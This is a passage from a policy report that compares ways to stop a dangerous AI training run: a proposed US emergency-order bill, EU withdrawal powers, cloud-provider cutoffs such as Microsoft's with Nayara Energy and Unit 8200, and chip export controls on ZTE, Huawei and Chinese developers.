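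The Secretary would act through the director of the federal cybersecurity agency and consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The order would have to be proportionate, and could require the company to suspend particular accounts, end all user access, stop the model from answering, or shut the system down. The department would also have to consider requiring companies to build in gentler options, such as slowing the system's responses, cutting its compute, disabling one capability, or moving customers to an earlier version. The last option might have given Anthropic's customers an orderly transfer to an older model in June.

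After an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The department would then have to verify compliance through an audit, remote data, on-site inspection or other forensic review.

Defying an emergency order could bring a fine of up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. The higher figure is about four times the daily cost of the 100,000 chips in the earlier illustration, so it would exceed the direct cost of leaving them idle. But a company that had just raised $65 billion, as Anthropic had, could pay it for a long time. The bill would also let the department refer a violation to the Attorney General, who could go to court.

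A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. Within 60 days of the order, the company could also challenge it in the federal appeals court in Washington. The bill has no clause on restarting, no expiry date for an order, and no test that a company must pass to have one lifted. The preserved weights would make recovery technically easy, but the Secretary would decide when it could happen, unless a court intervened.

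### Whether the bill covers a model still in training

The bill would not cover a new model in its first training run. It would apply only if the developer offers the system to others and earns money from it, and the required controls concern answering prompts, user access and the system's operation. No clause mentions training. If a model is already on sale and undergoing further training, an order to "shut down such technology" might arguably extend to that training. Otherwise, a developer could keep a dangerous model in-house and continue training it.

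At the end of November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, newly elected to the fourth-ranking post among House Democrats, wanted it passed before this Congress ended in early January. If it doesn't pass by then, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Other powers to block a model

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three other proposals in Congress that would let a new regulator in the Commerce Department block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would do so without binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers get approval before releasing an advanced model, so a model like Fable could be blocked before anyone depended on it. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to regulating training, because it would let the government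 require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so it would do little to stop a run already under way.

The European Union already has the power to take AI models off the market. Article 93 of its AI Act lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model, one that can do many kinds of task, to restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect in August 2026. Like the American order, these measures limit who can get the model, so a developer outside Europe could comply and keep training.

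### Judged on the five tests

A domestic order can be very fast. Anthropic complied in under five hours, but that order restricted access, and the United States has not tested one against a training run. Compliance was easy to verify in June because any customer could see that the models were gone. Outsiders could not see a halted training run in the same way, so an order to stop one would need inspections like those in the Kill Switch Act. The measure is highly reversible, since Commerce withdrew its order with a letter and the models returned almost at once, although Anthropic still has new obligations and faces the threat of another order. Collateral harm was large because a rule about foreigners cut off every user, including people defending computer networks. The risk of escalation was low, since a customer responded by suing and Anthropic by negotiating. The longer-term danger is that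 foreign governments and businesses will stop relying on American models.

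## Cloud cutoffs: Microsoft, Nayara Energy and Israel's Unit 8200

The order to Anthropic didn't restrict training, and the Kill Switch Act mostly wouldn't either. A cloud provider could stop a training run directly if the developer rents chips from it. The best public evidence of how such a cutoff works comes from customers that weren't training AI models. In 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner, and disabled some services used by Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit.

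### How a provider suspends a customer

A cloud provider can suspend a customer by disabling the accounts the customer uses to reach its rented machines and stored files. The customer's programs may then stop and its files become unreachable, but both stay on the provider's disks, so the provider can restore everything later.

A cloud provider can cut off a customer on contractual or legal grounds. In the Israeli case, Microsoft (2025) relied on its standard terms, which prohibit using its cloud for mass surveillance of civilians. Sanctions can forbid a company to serve a particular customer whatever the contract allows. A provider enforcing its own terms can choose how much to switch off and when to restore it.

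Under Microsoft's standard data-protection terms, a customer has 90 days after its subscription ends to copy its data before Microsoft deletes it. But a suspended customer may lose access immediately. An AI developer could then lose access to the chips and, unless it keeps copies elsewhere, to every checkpoint of its model.

### Nayara Energy

The Russian oil company Rosneft owns part of Nayara Energy, which runs a refinery in India that can process 400,000 barrels a day. On 18 July 2025 the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara over Russia's war in Ukraine. Within ten days Microsoft had suspended Nayara's access to Outlook email, Teams messaging and cloud tools. Nayara complained that it could not reach "its own data, proprietary tools, and products", although it had paid for its licences in full, according to The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High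 Court* (2025).

Within days of the cutoff, Nayara turned to Rediff, an Indian internet firm, for basic email. Rediff could not recover the messages and files on Microsoft's servers, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft suspends Nayara's digital tool access after EU sanctions*.

Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, arguing that its licences were valid, that its business came under Indian jurisdiction, and that Microsoft should have given notice. On 28 July the judge called on Microsoft to respond, and on 30 July, just before the next hearing, Microsoft restored the services. The outage therefore lasted 12 days at most.

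Accounts of the legal result differ. Nayara announced that the court had disposed of the petition in its favour, and WorldECR's *Indian court rules for sanctioned refiner in Microsoft services dispute* (2025) repeated this. Thyagarajan's *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored* reports that Nayara withdrew the case once it had its services back. The withdrawal is the better guide to the result, and it means the court probably never decided whether the suspension was lawful.

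Microsoft didn't explain in detail why it restored Nayara's services. It was still talking to the EU about keeping them running, according to Lokmat Times' *Microsoft restores services to Russian oil firm Nayara Energy after court case* (2025). The sanctions remained in force, so Microsoft must have concluded that they allowed more than the suspension implied. It may have been too cautious at first, which is understandable for a company that faces penalties if it does too little.

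The refinery did cut production that month, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes this to a shortage of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts. After Microsoft restored everything, Nayara reported "no disruption to business continuity" and no damage to its data, as quoted in Rediff's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara* (2025). That fits poorly with its complaint to the court about losing critical services. Nayara could still refine oil without Outlook, but losing rented chips would stop a developer's training run.

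Outsiders cannot always tell who disconnected a customer. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, had lost his Microsoft email account after the United States sanctioned him. Microsoft denied that it had ever stopped or suspended its services to the court, and said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to Khan's disconnection. Its account does not make clear whether Microsoft or the court disabled the mailbox.

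### Unit 8200

On 6 August 2025 The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence agency, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls, collected through mass surveillance in Gaza and the West Bank. Nine days later Microsoft announced a formal review by the law firm Covington & Burling.

Microsoft's privacy commitments barred the reviewers from opening the customer's files, so they worked from Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents and messages, as its president told employees in September (Smith, in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*). These records supported parts of The Guardian's report, including details of the Israeli defence ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. Smith thanked the newspaper because its sources had information that Microsoft could not access.

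A provider hosting a dangerous training run might similarly know from its billing records that a customer was using thousands of chips, but not necessarily what the customer was training or how dangerous the model had become. Microsoft had prohibited the kind of surveillance Unit 8200 was conducting for years, but enforced the rule against the unit only after a newspaper investigation.

Microsoft disabled only certain subscriptions, including the storage and AI services in question. It continued its cybersecurity work for Israel.

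By then Unit 8200 had apparently moved the recordings out of the Netherlands. According to Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, the archive held as much as 8,000 terabytes, and the move seems to have happened in early August, within days of the article. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to put the data on Amazon's cloud. CBS News notes that neither Amazon nor the Israeli military replied to The Guardian's questions about the plan, so the claim about Amazon rests on anonymous sources. If the account is right, Microsoft's cutoff came about seven weeks too late to keep the unit from its data.

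The archive was more than 10,000 times the size of the final weights of the K2 Team's largest model. A full checkpoint is several times larger than the weights alone, but a developer with a few days' warning could still copy one out easily. A public review like Microsoft's may be fair to the customer, but it would give a developer that warning.

The cutoff may also have had a side effect that Microsoft probably did not foresee. The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK* (2026) reports that the cutoff is complicating the American prosecution of Mahmoud al-Muhtadi, a Gazan accused of joining the attacks of 7 October 2023. Al-Muhtadi has asked the court to halt the authentication of six recordings that prosecutors are using as evidence. This is one small outlet's account, and the court may still accept the recordings.

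In June 2026, Microsoft responded to the Unit 8200 case by announcing stricter human-rights checks on its dealings with security agencies worldwide and new channels for employees to report concerns, according to *אחרי הסערה סביב צה"ל ו-8200* (אדלסון, 2026).

### What a cutoff would do to a training run

A cloud provider could probably stop a run on rented chips within hours of deciding to. If it kept the checkpoints and restored service after 12 days, the longest Nayara can have waited, the run could resume from the latest checkpoint. In the earlier illustration of 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each, the idle time would cost about $58 million. The provider would bear some of that if it could not charge rent during the suspension.

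A cutoff does nothing to a developer that owns its data centre, so its usefulness depends on how much frontier training runs on rented hardware. Public figures on this are incomplete. Google and Meta train largely in their own data centres. OpenAI and Anthropic have relied heavily on data centres owned by other companies, and in October 2025 Microsoft announced that OpenAI had committed to buying another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. That figure covers serving customers as well as training.

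IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from an AI policy think tank, cites reports that Chinese companies could be renting American computing power equal to 670,000 H100 chips. This would raise China's access to advanced AI compute by about 60% in 2026. If those numbers are right, rented American chips would supply roughly three-eighths of the advanced AI compute available to China.

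Large developers also tend to rent from several providers, so one provider's refusal would stop only the runs on its own machines. The developer might move its most important run to another provider, displacing some of its other work. A complete cutoff would need all the providers to act together, which in practice means a government order.

Providers have little reason to act without one. A frontier developer can be one of a cloud company's largest customers, and sometimes an investment too, as Anthropic is for Amazon. Microsoft gave up some Israeli business under pressure from employees and investors but kept the rest. Cutting off OpenAI would cost it far more.

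A provider could limit the damage by suspending only the subscriptions used for training, much as Microsoft did with Unit 8200. This works if the developer keeps training and customer service on separate machines. If the developer can move work freely between them, the provider must either leave it some chips to train on or take its products offline as well.

### Control over foreign customers

For years, US export law treated renting out a chip differently from selling it. *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026), by the law firm Freshfields, explains that data centres in Southeast Asia and the Middle East could therefore give Chinese companies remote use of chips those companies were not allowed to buy. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, the Commerce Department had allowed this since 2009, in advisory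 opinions on cloud services that also weakened its case against Anthropic.

That changed on 19 November 2026. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The department will decide applications case by case. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt.

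"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is around 760 H100s, roughly a twentieth of the number Meta used to train Llama 3. Splitting a run between sites would not avoid the rule, because the rule counts data centres that share work over a network as one (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The rule also applies if a data centre acquires chips for permitted customers and later reassigns them to Chinese customers.

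The rule could deprive Chinese developers of a lot of compute, but it's a poor tool for stopping a run already under way. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Many training runs would finish in that time. The threatened penalty also applies to later chip purchases, so an operator that already has all the chips it wants may have less to fear.

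The licence requirement also appears not to cover a Chinese company renting chips that have never left the United States. It applies to exporting chips or transferring them abroad, and the bureau's stated aim is to control computing power in foreign data centres.

The Remote Access Security Act could close that gap by letting the bureau regulate remote access. The House passed it 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The Senate had not passed its version when the November rule came out. Even if the bill became law, the bureau would have to write regulations naming the customers and chips concerned before anyone was cut off.

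The two chambers also disagree about which services to cover. The Senate text covers only rented basic infrastructure, such as bare machines. IAPS objects that the same customer could instead train a model on a managed platform, where the provider runs more of the software, and wants the bill to include those platforms. The House text is broad enough to cover finished software as well. That could give the bureau clear authority over access to hosted AI models, which it lacked when it acted against Anthropic in June.

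These powers are of little use if the provider doesn't know who its customer is. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies and their foreign resellers verify customers' identities, much as banks do. According to Blank Rome's *US Department of Commerce Publishes Proposed Rule*, the proposal would also require providers to report foreign customers who train large models that could help with cyberattacks, and would let the department bar particular foreign customers or countries from American cloud services.

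That power to bar a customer is the closest the American proposals come to a cloud halt order against a foreign developer. But the rule was still not final in 2026, according to *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, a blog post by VOVE ID, a company that sells identity checks.

Narrower checks are already in force. Since January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) has made some chip licences conditional on identity checks to prevent unauthorised remote access. The November rule requires overseas data centres to identify their end users if they serve companies from countries including China, Russia, Iran or Cuba (ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, 2026). In June, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar proposed the Cloud Security Act, which would let providers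 voluntarily report suspected misuse to the department (IANS' *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*, 2026).

### The move to domestic providers

Every cutoff gives other customers reason to wonder whether they could lose service too. In October 2025 the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the International Criminal Court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from Germany. The same month, the German state of Schleswig-Holstein finished moving more than 40,000 government mailboxes off Microsoft's systems. The state's plans predated these disputes, so the cutoffs can't fully explain the move away from Microsoft.

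In April 2025, Microsoft promised European governments that it would go to court against any order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe. The promise did not help Nayara, an Indian customer that later lost its service because of European sanctions.

Moving a training run is much harder than moving email. A domestic provider would need tens of thousands of advanced chips, which are scarce and mostly designed in America. Even Unit 8200, which had good reason to distrust American cloud companies, reportedly planned to move from one American provider to another. Governments will probably move their email and files to domestic providers well before their AI training. But a developer that fears a cutoff can also build its own data centre, and a cloud cutoff would then no longer stop its training run.

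### Judged on the five tests

A cutoff can stop a run on rented chips within hours, but it has no effect on a developer that owns its data centre, and the American rules on foreign customers take months to work. The provider can verify that its own machines have stopped, but neither it nor anyone else can easily tell whether the developer has resumed the run elsewhere from a copy. A cutoff is easy to reverse if the provider preserves the files and reserves the chips for the customer. Nayara got its data back intact, but lost trust may take much longer to recover. Collateral harm depends on how precisely the provider can separate training from the customer's other work. Escalation has been mild so far. Nayara went to court and Unit 8200 apparently moved its data, but a government might respond more forcefully if a foreign provider shut down its leading AI developer.

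## Chip cutoffs: ZTE, Huawei and China's AI developers

Cloud providers cannot cut off a developer that owns its data centre, but the developer still has to buy chips. The United States has used that dependence against Chinese companies since 2018, with uneven results. It brought the telecoms manufacturer ZTE to a standstill within weeks and badly damaged Huawei, which later recovered. Since October 2022 it has restricted AI chip sales to all of China, but Chinese developers have kept training new models. Much of the difference comes from how the companies used their chips. ZTE needed a constant supply because it built them into its products, whereas a developer can reuse the same chips for many training runs.

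### ZTE's 89 days

In 2018 ZTE was China's second-largest maker of telecoms equipment and the fourth-largest seller of smartphones in the United States, according to JD Supra. It had already pleaded guilty to breaking American sanctions and paid $892 million in penalties, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. lifts ban on ZTE* (2018). Its 2017 settlement also banned it from receiving American exports, but the Commerce Department suspended the ban as long as ZTE kept its promises. The department then found that ZTE had lied about punishing the employees involved.

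On 15 April 2018 the Commerce Department activated its suspended ban on supplying ZTE with American goods, software and technology. The ban took effect immediately and was due to last until March 2025, according to Covington's *Department of Commerce Activates Denial Order Against Chinese Telecommunications Company ZTE* (2018). ZTE (2018) protested that it had hired a global team of compliance experts and put its chief executive in charge of a compliance committee. On 9 May, 24 days after the order, it told the Hong Kong stock exchange that its main operations had ceased.

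American companies supplied an estimated 25 to 30% of the components in ZTE's products, including Qualcomm's processors and Corning's glass. Losing them was enough to stop production because ZTE couldn't complete its phones without them, and switching to another processor would have meant redesigning and retesting each phone. The order was simple for suppliers to follow because it named ZTE, and any supplier that ignored it risked prosecution.

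The ban ended almost as abruptly. On 13 May President Trump tweeted that he and China's president, Xi Jinping, were working together to get ZTE back into business. A deal on 7 June required ZTE to pay a $1 billion fine, place another $400 million in escrow, replace its board and senior leadership, and fund American compliance monitors for ten years (Benton Institute, *Commerce Dept Lifts Ban on US Suppliers Selling to Chinese Firm ZTE*). The ban stayed in place until ZTE had met the main terms (Thompson Hine, 2018). On 13 July ZTE deposited the escrow money and the Commerce Department lifted the ban (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Commerce Department Lifts Ban After ZTE Deposits Final Tranche*, 2018).

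While ZTE was still working to meet those terms, the department let suppliers support ZTE's existing networks and phones, according to Baker McKenzie's *Commerce Department Terminates ZTE Denial Order Issued April 15, 2018*. This spared telecoms operators and their customers some of the harm. ZTE lost about 7 billion yuan (roughly $1 billion) in 2018 and returned to profit in 2019.

ZTE paid heavily and changed its management, but trade talks strongly influenced when the United States lifted the ban. The Los Angeles Times reported that China had made lifting it a key demand in those talks. A government that stopped an AI developer in the same way could face similar pressure to let the developer resume, even if the danger had not passed.

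### Huawei's fall and recovery

In May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei, China's largest telecoms manufacturer, on the Entity List, which meant that suppliers needed a licence to send it American products. But Huawei designed many of its own processors, and TSMC made them in Taiwan, mostly outside the scope of American export law. Huawei also stockpiled parts. Its revenue rose by 19% in 2019 and by another 4% in 2020.

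The department closed the gap in 2020. In May it extended the licence requirement to chips that foreign factories made to Huawei's designs with American equipment or software, which nearly every advanced factory uses. In August it added chips designed by other companies. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in mid-September, and Huawei's revenue fell by 29%, from 891 billion yuan (about $137 billion) in 2020 to 637 billion in 2021. Some of that fall came from losing Honor, a phone brand that Huawei sold because it couldn't get enough parts.

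Huawei survived because it had a large network equipment business, government support, and more cash and engineers than ZTE. The department also kept licensing some older products, such as Qualcomm's 4G chips. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, said in 2023 that the company had replaced 13,000 components and redesigned 4,000 circuit boards. That August it released a phone with an advanced processor made by SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer. By 2024 its revenue had recovered to 862 billion yuan, 3% below the 2020 peak.

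Huawei is now China's leading designer of AI chips too, though its recovery relied partly on foreign-made components. In 2024 TSMC discovered that a component it had made for another customer had ended up in one of Huawei's AI processors. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security tightened its rules for chip factories again in November 2026, leaving designers in restricted countries fewer ways to get such chips made.

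ZTE's ban ended long before the company could have replaced its American suppliers. Huawei, which had far greater resources, needed about three years after the 2020 rules to get an advanced phone processor from a Chinese factory. Nobody knows whether ZTE would have survived the full seven-year ban, but a cutoff that lasts long enough gives its target time and a strong reason to replace the supplier.

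### Stock and flow

A chip cutoff stops new deliveries but leaves a developer with the chips it has already installed. ZTE depended on new deliveries because every phone it sold used up parts. A training run depends almost entirely on installed chips, apart from some spares to replace broken machines.

Suppose a developer owns 100,000 chips and expects another 20,000 each month. It is one month into a three-month run when its supplier's government stops all deliveries. The run finishes on time two months later. The developer's next run is due to start a year after the cutoff and needs 1 million chip-months of work, where a chip-month is one chip running for a month. Deliveries would have added 240,000 chips by then, and the run would have taken just under three months on all 340,000, but it takes ten months on the original 100,000.

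More generally, if a developer has *N* chips, expects *d* more each month, and starts its next run *m* months after the cutoff, the cutoff makes that run take 1 + *dm*/*N* times as long. In the example, that is 3.4 times. A cutoff therefore slows a fast-growing developer most, and has very little effect on one that already owns the chips it wants.

The real delay could be longer, because the missing chips would probably have been faster than the old ones and some of the old ones would have broken. It could be shorter if the developer bought chips elsewhere or found a way to train with less compute. Either way, the cutoff would delay the next run without halting the current one.

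After a cutoff, developers can keep training models on chips they already have. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model in late 2024 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, about a year after the United States banned sales of the H800 to China.

American officials have mostly not restricted chips that are already installed. In May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security clarified that exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. It also told legitimate data-centre operators that they could keep using and servicing the chips they had "until further notice," according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). That wording suggests the bureau might try to restrict installed chips later. The bureau could put real pressure on a data centre in Malaysia that wants more American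 chips, but it has little leverage over one inside China.

In *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) at SemiAnalysis, a firm that tracks the chip industry, argue that the United States is better off when Chinese developers rent American chips outside China. They argue that it can then watch what the developers do and cut them off "almost instantly," whereas it can't switch off a chip that Huawei has made and installed in China.

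If the only aim is to stop a run already under way, Patel and colleagues are right. But that leverage helps only if a government is prepared to use it, and until then the Chinese developer can train on the chips. A government worried about the next few years of Chinese AI might reasonably prefer to deny the compute now, even though it would lose a way of stopping a particular run later.

### Controls on AI chips since 2022

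The United States first restricted AI chips for the whole of China on 7 October 2022. Nvidia responded by designing the H800 and the similar A800, which fell outside the rules because they exchanged data with other chips more slowly than the restricted versions. The Commerce Department extended the rules to cover both chips in October 2023. Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Comprehensive Upgrade of Its Controls on Semiconductor Exports to China* (2023) notes that the new rules were due to take effect on 17 November, but the government told Nvidia that they applied to some of its products immediately. Nvidia then designed another chip for China, the H20, with much less processing power but a lot of fast memory.

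In December 2024 the department also restricted high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor in an AI chip and feeds it data. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* cites an estimate that this memory is roughly half the cost of manufacturing an Nvidia AI chip. Any Chinese company needs this memory to build a competing chip, so the restriction targeted China's own production as well as its imports.

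After that, policy changed direction several times. *The H20 Problem*, from the Washington think tank IFP, argued in April 2025 that H20 sales already broke a rule against supplying Chinese supercomputers. Shortly afterwards the government told Nvidia the same thing, and sales stopped. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for H20 inventory and purchase commitments. Three months later, as Becher describes in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, the administration let sales resume. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the reversal was part of a trade deal over rare-earth magnets. Over the following weeks Beijing began to discourage Chinese companies from buying the H20, partly because of an allegation, which Nvidia denied, that the chip could be disabled remotely.

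In December 2025 Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the much more powerful H200. The next month the Bureau of Industry and Security began reviewing such sales case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. The government also routed the chips through the United States on their way to China so that it could charge a 25% tariff. The government approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

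This time Beijing held up the sales. In early November 2026 about 600,000 H200s were stuck in Hong Kong because China had not approved large-scale imports, and several big internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had sold $2.4 billion of these older licensed products to China in the latest quarter but was no longer shipping them, and she gave no reason for the change.

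As of the start of December 2026, the US will consider licences to export Nvidia's H200 to China, but China mostly keeps the chip out and Nvidia has stopped sending it. Newer Nvidia chips remain off limits.

The November rule on remote access also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because the bureau considers diversion from those countries too likely. Companies with an American parent are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. Some shipments already in transit have a 30-day grace period, according to Morrison Foerster.

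### How many chips still reach Chinese developers

Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have ended up in China. They give no chip count, but if each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, there would be just over a million. The count would be lower if many are newer chips, which use more power but also do more computation.

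Some of the evidence comes from public trade statistics. China records importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan records exporting to China. Taiwan records where it ships a server, while China records where the server was made, so a server that goes from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China appears only in the Chinese figure. The gap suggests that a lot of servers reach China through other countries, but many of them are ordinary servers that China may legally buy.

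Nanos and colleagues identify the AI servers by price. Servers passing through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary machines. The researchers estimate the value of the AI servers visible in public statistics at about $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 for a server with eight AI chips, that would be around 220,000 chips.

Price evidence convincingly shows that AI chips are getting through, but the total is much less certain. The 1.5-gigawatt figure depends on private data that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers. Nvidia's position has moved closer to the firm's, however. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December that he now believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips, according to PBS News.

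Chinese companies have also obtained chips without smuggling them into China. In May 2025 the administration stopped enforcing a worldwide licensing rule from the last days of the Biden presidency, and Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries took advantage of the resulting uncertainty for a year. The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole* cites one industry source's estimate that hundreds of thousands of advanced chips may have reached Chinese-linked companies abroad in that time. Chinese companies also rent computing power from American owners, which one estimate cited earlier put at the equivalent of 670,000 H100s.

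China's own output is small by comparison. IFP (2026) estimated in March that the January rule could allow exports of up to a million chips, mostly H200s, with about four times the computing power of all the chips China could manufacture in 2026. That implies domestic production equal to roughly 250,000 H200s. The chips waiting in Hong Kong would then equal more than two years of Chinese output at that rate.

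These figures overlap, and some are little more than informed guesses, so adding them up would not give a reliable total. But they suggest that in 2026, four years after the first controls, Chinese developers still depended mainly on American chips.

Enforcement can cut chip shipments quickly when suppliers are frightened enough. Within about two weeks of the November rule, Nvidia had reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and Dell and Supermicro had told customers there that they couldn't ship existing orders. Nanos and colleagues add that banks had suspended loans for related projects and that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips.

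### What the controls have achieved

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated at the start of 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. That estimate doesn't settle the dispute between supporters and critics of the controls, because nobody knows how large the gap would have been if China had been free to buy chips. Chinese developers also learn from the answers of American models, and Chinese companies publish many of their own models and methods, so differences in compute don't produce proportional differences in ability.

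Some of the best evidence that the controls hurt comes from the developers they restrict. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Huawei chips, run into persistent technical faults, and gone back to Nvidia's for training, which delayed the release. As the stock-and-flow argument would predict, the shortage slowed the next model, and there is no public record of the controls stopping a Chinese run already under way.

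Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure in May 2025, saying that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years. Nvidia has a commercial interest in loosening the controls, but others have made a similar case. Castellano (2026), in *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors*, argues that Washington may have given Huawei, Cambricon and other Chinese chipmakers an opening that subsidies never could.

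This argument has some merit, since Huawei's experience after 2020 shows how a ban can push a company to replace its suppliers. But Beijing's response to the H200 suggests that American restrictions are not the only reason for China's shift to domestic chips. The H200 was better than any chip Chinese factories could make in quantity, and Chinese companies wanted more computing power. When the United States offered it to China, Beijing still restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. The Chinese government would probably have favoured domestic chips under a looser American policy too, though perhaps less urgently.

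*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, suggests why the effect of the controls may fade even if nobody relaxes them. In its economic model, a developer pursues an AI capability when it is worth more than it costs to acquire. Export controls raise that cost, but better hardware, better methods and the spread of knowledge keep lowering it. More developers can therefore afford the capability over time, and eventually there may be too many for a government to police. Sytsma concludes that controls delay the spread of a capability, and that governments should use the delay to develop safeguards against the harm an AI model could do. The economic model is stylised and doesn't estimate how much delay the present controls have caused.

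U.S. chip export controls have made compute scarcer and more expensive for Chinese developers, and have probably helped keep their models some months behind. They haven't prevented those developers from training models close to the frontier, and they would do little to help a government stop a particular dangerous run within a week.

### Retaliation through minerals and car parts

China also controls supplies that other countries need. It dominates the refining of rare earths, metals used in strong magnets for cars, wind turbines and weapons, and is the main producer of gallium and germanium, which go into some chips and optical equipment. In December 2024, one day after the United States restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Its rare-earth restrictions of April 2025 were mainly a response to Trump's tariffs,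 but they gave Beijing something to trade for access to the H20.

The dispute over Nexperia began in late September 2025, when the Dutch government took control of the company under a rarely used Cold War law, citing national security and poor management. Nexperia is based in the Netherlands but owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, and makes cheap, basic chips for parts such as car lights and airbags. The United States had put Wingtech on the Entity List in 2024, and extended the list's restrictions to subsidiaries, including Nexperia, in September 2025. According to a court filing described by Newsday, American officials had told the Dutch government that Nexperia should remove its Chinese chief executive to avoid trade restrictions.

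China responded in early October by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory. Carmakers soon ran short of chips, and Honda had to shut a plant in Mexico. The chips had nothing to do with training AI models, and neither Honda nor its workers had any part in the dispute.

On 9 October China also announced much wider rare-earth controls, which would have required licences even for some foreign-made products containing small amounts of Chinese material. Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff. He and Xi agreed a truce at the end of the month, and both governments then withdrew some of their measures:

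| Measure | Imposed | Result by late November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the US | December 2024 | Suspended for about a year |
| Chinese licences for seven rare earths | April 2025 | Still in force, with easier licensing |
| US restrictions on subsidiaries of listed companies | September 2025 | Suspended for a year |
| Dutch control of Nexperia | September 2025 | Suspended |
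| Chinese block on Nexperia's exports | October 2025 | Lifted |
| Wider Chinese rare-earth controls | October 2025 | Suspended for a year |

Most of these are suspensions, so the government concerned can reinstate the measures without starting again. Nexperia didn't return to normal either. China was allowing exports again by 7 November, according to Bloomberg's *Nexperia Spat Eases as Chip Flows Open Door to Dutch Retreat* (2025), and the Dutch minister suspended his order on 19 November. But a Dutch court decision still limited Wingtech's control, and Nexperia's headquarters and its Chinese unit were still arguing over supplies of wafers, the silicon discs that chips are cut from. Newsday quoted Nexperia as saying that full recovery required further cooperation from its Chinese entities.

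Fear of retaliation hasn't stopped the United States from tightening controls. It announced the November 2026 rule in the same week that Trump was due to travel to China (Wright 2026, *Trump Admin Moves to Strangle China's Remote Access to American AI Chips*). But Washington has also repeatedly bargained with chip restrictions. It traded away the ban on ZTE in 2018, the H20 ban in July 2025 and, for a year, the subsidiaries rule in November 2025. Retaliation has sometimes worked, so a rival that expects Washington to bargain has good reason to retaliate.

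### Judged on the five tests

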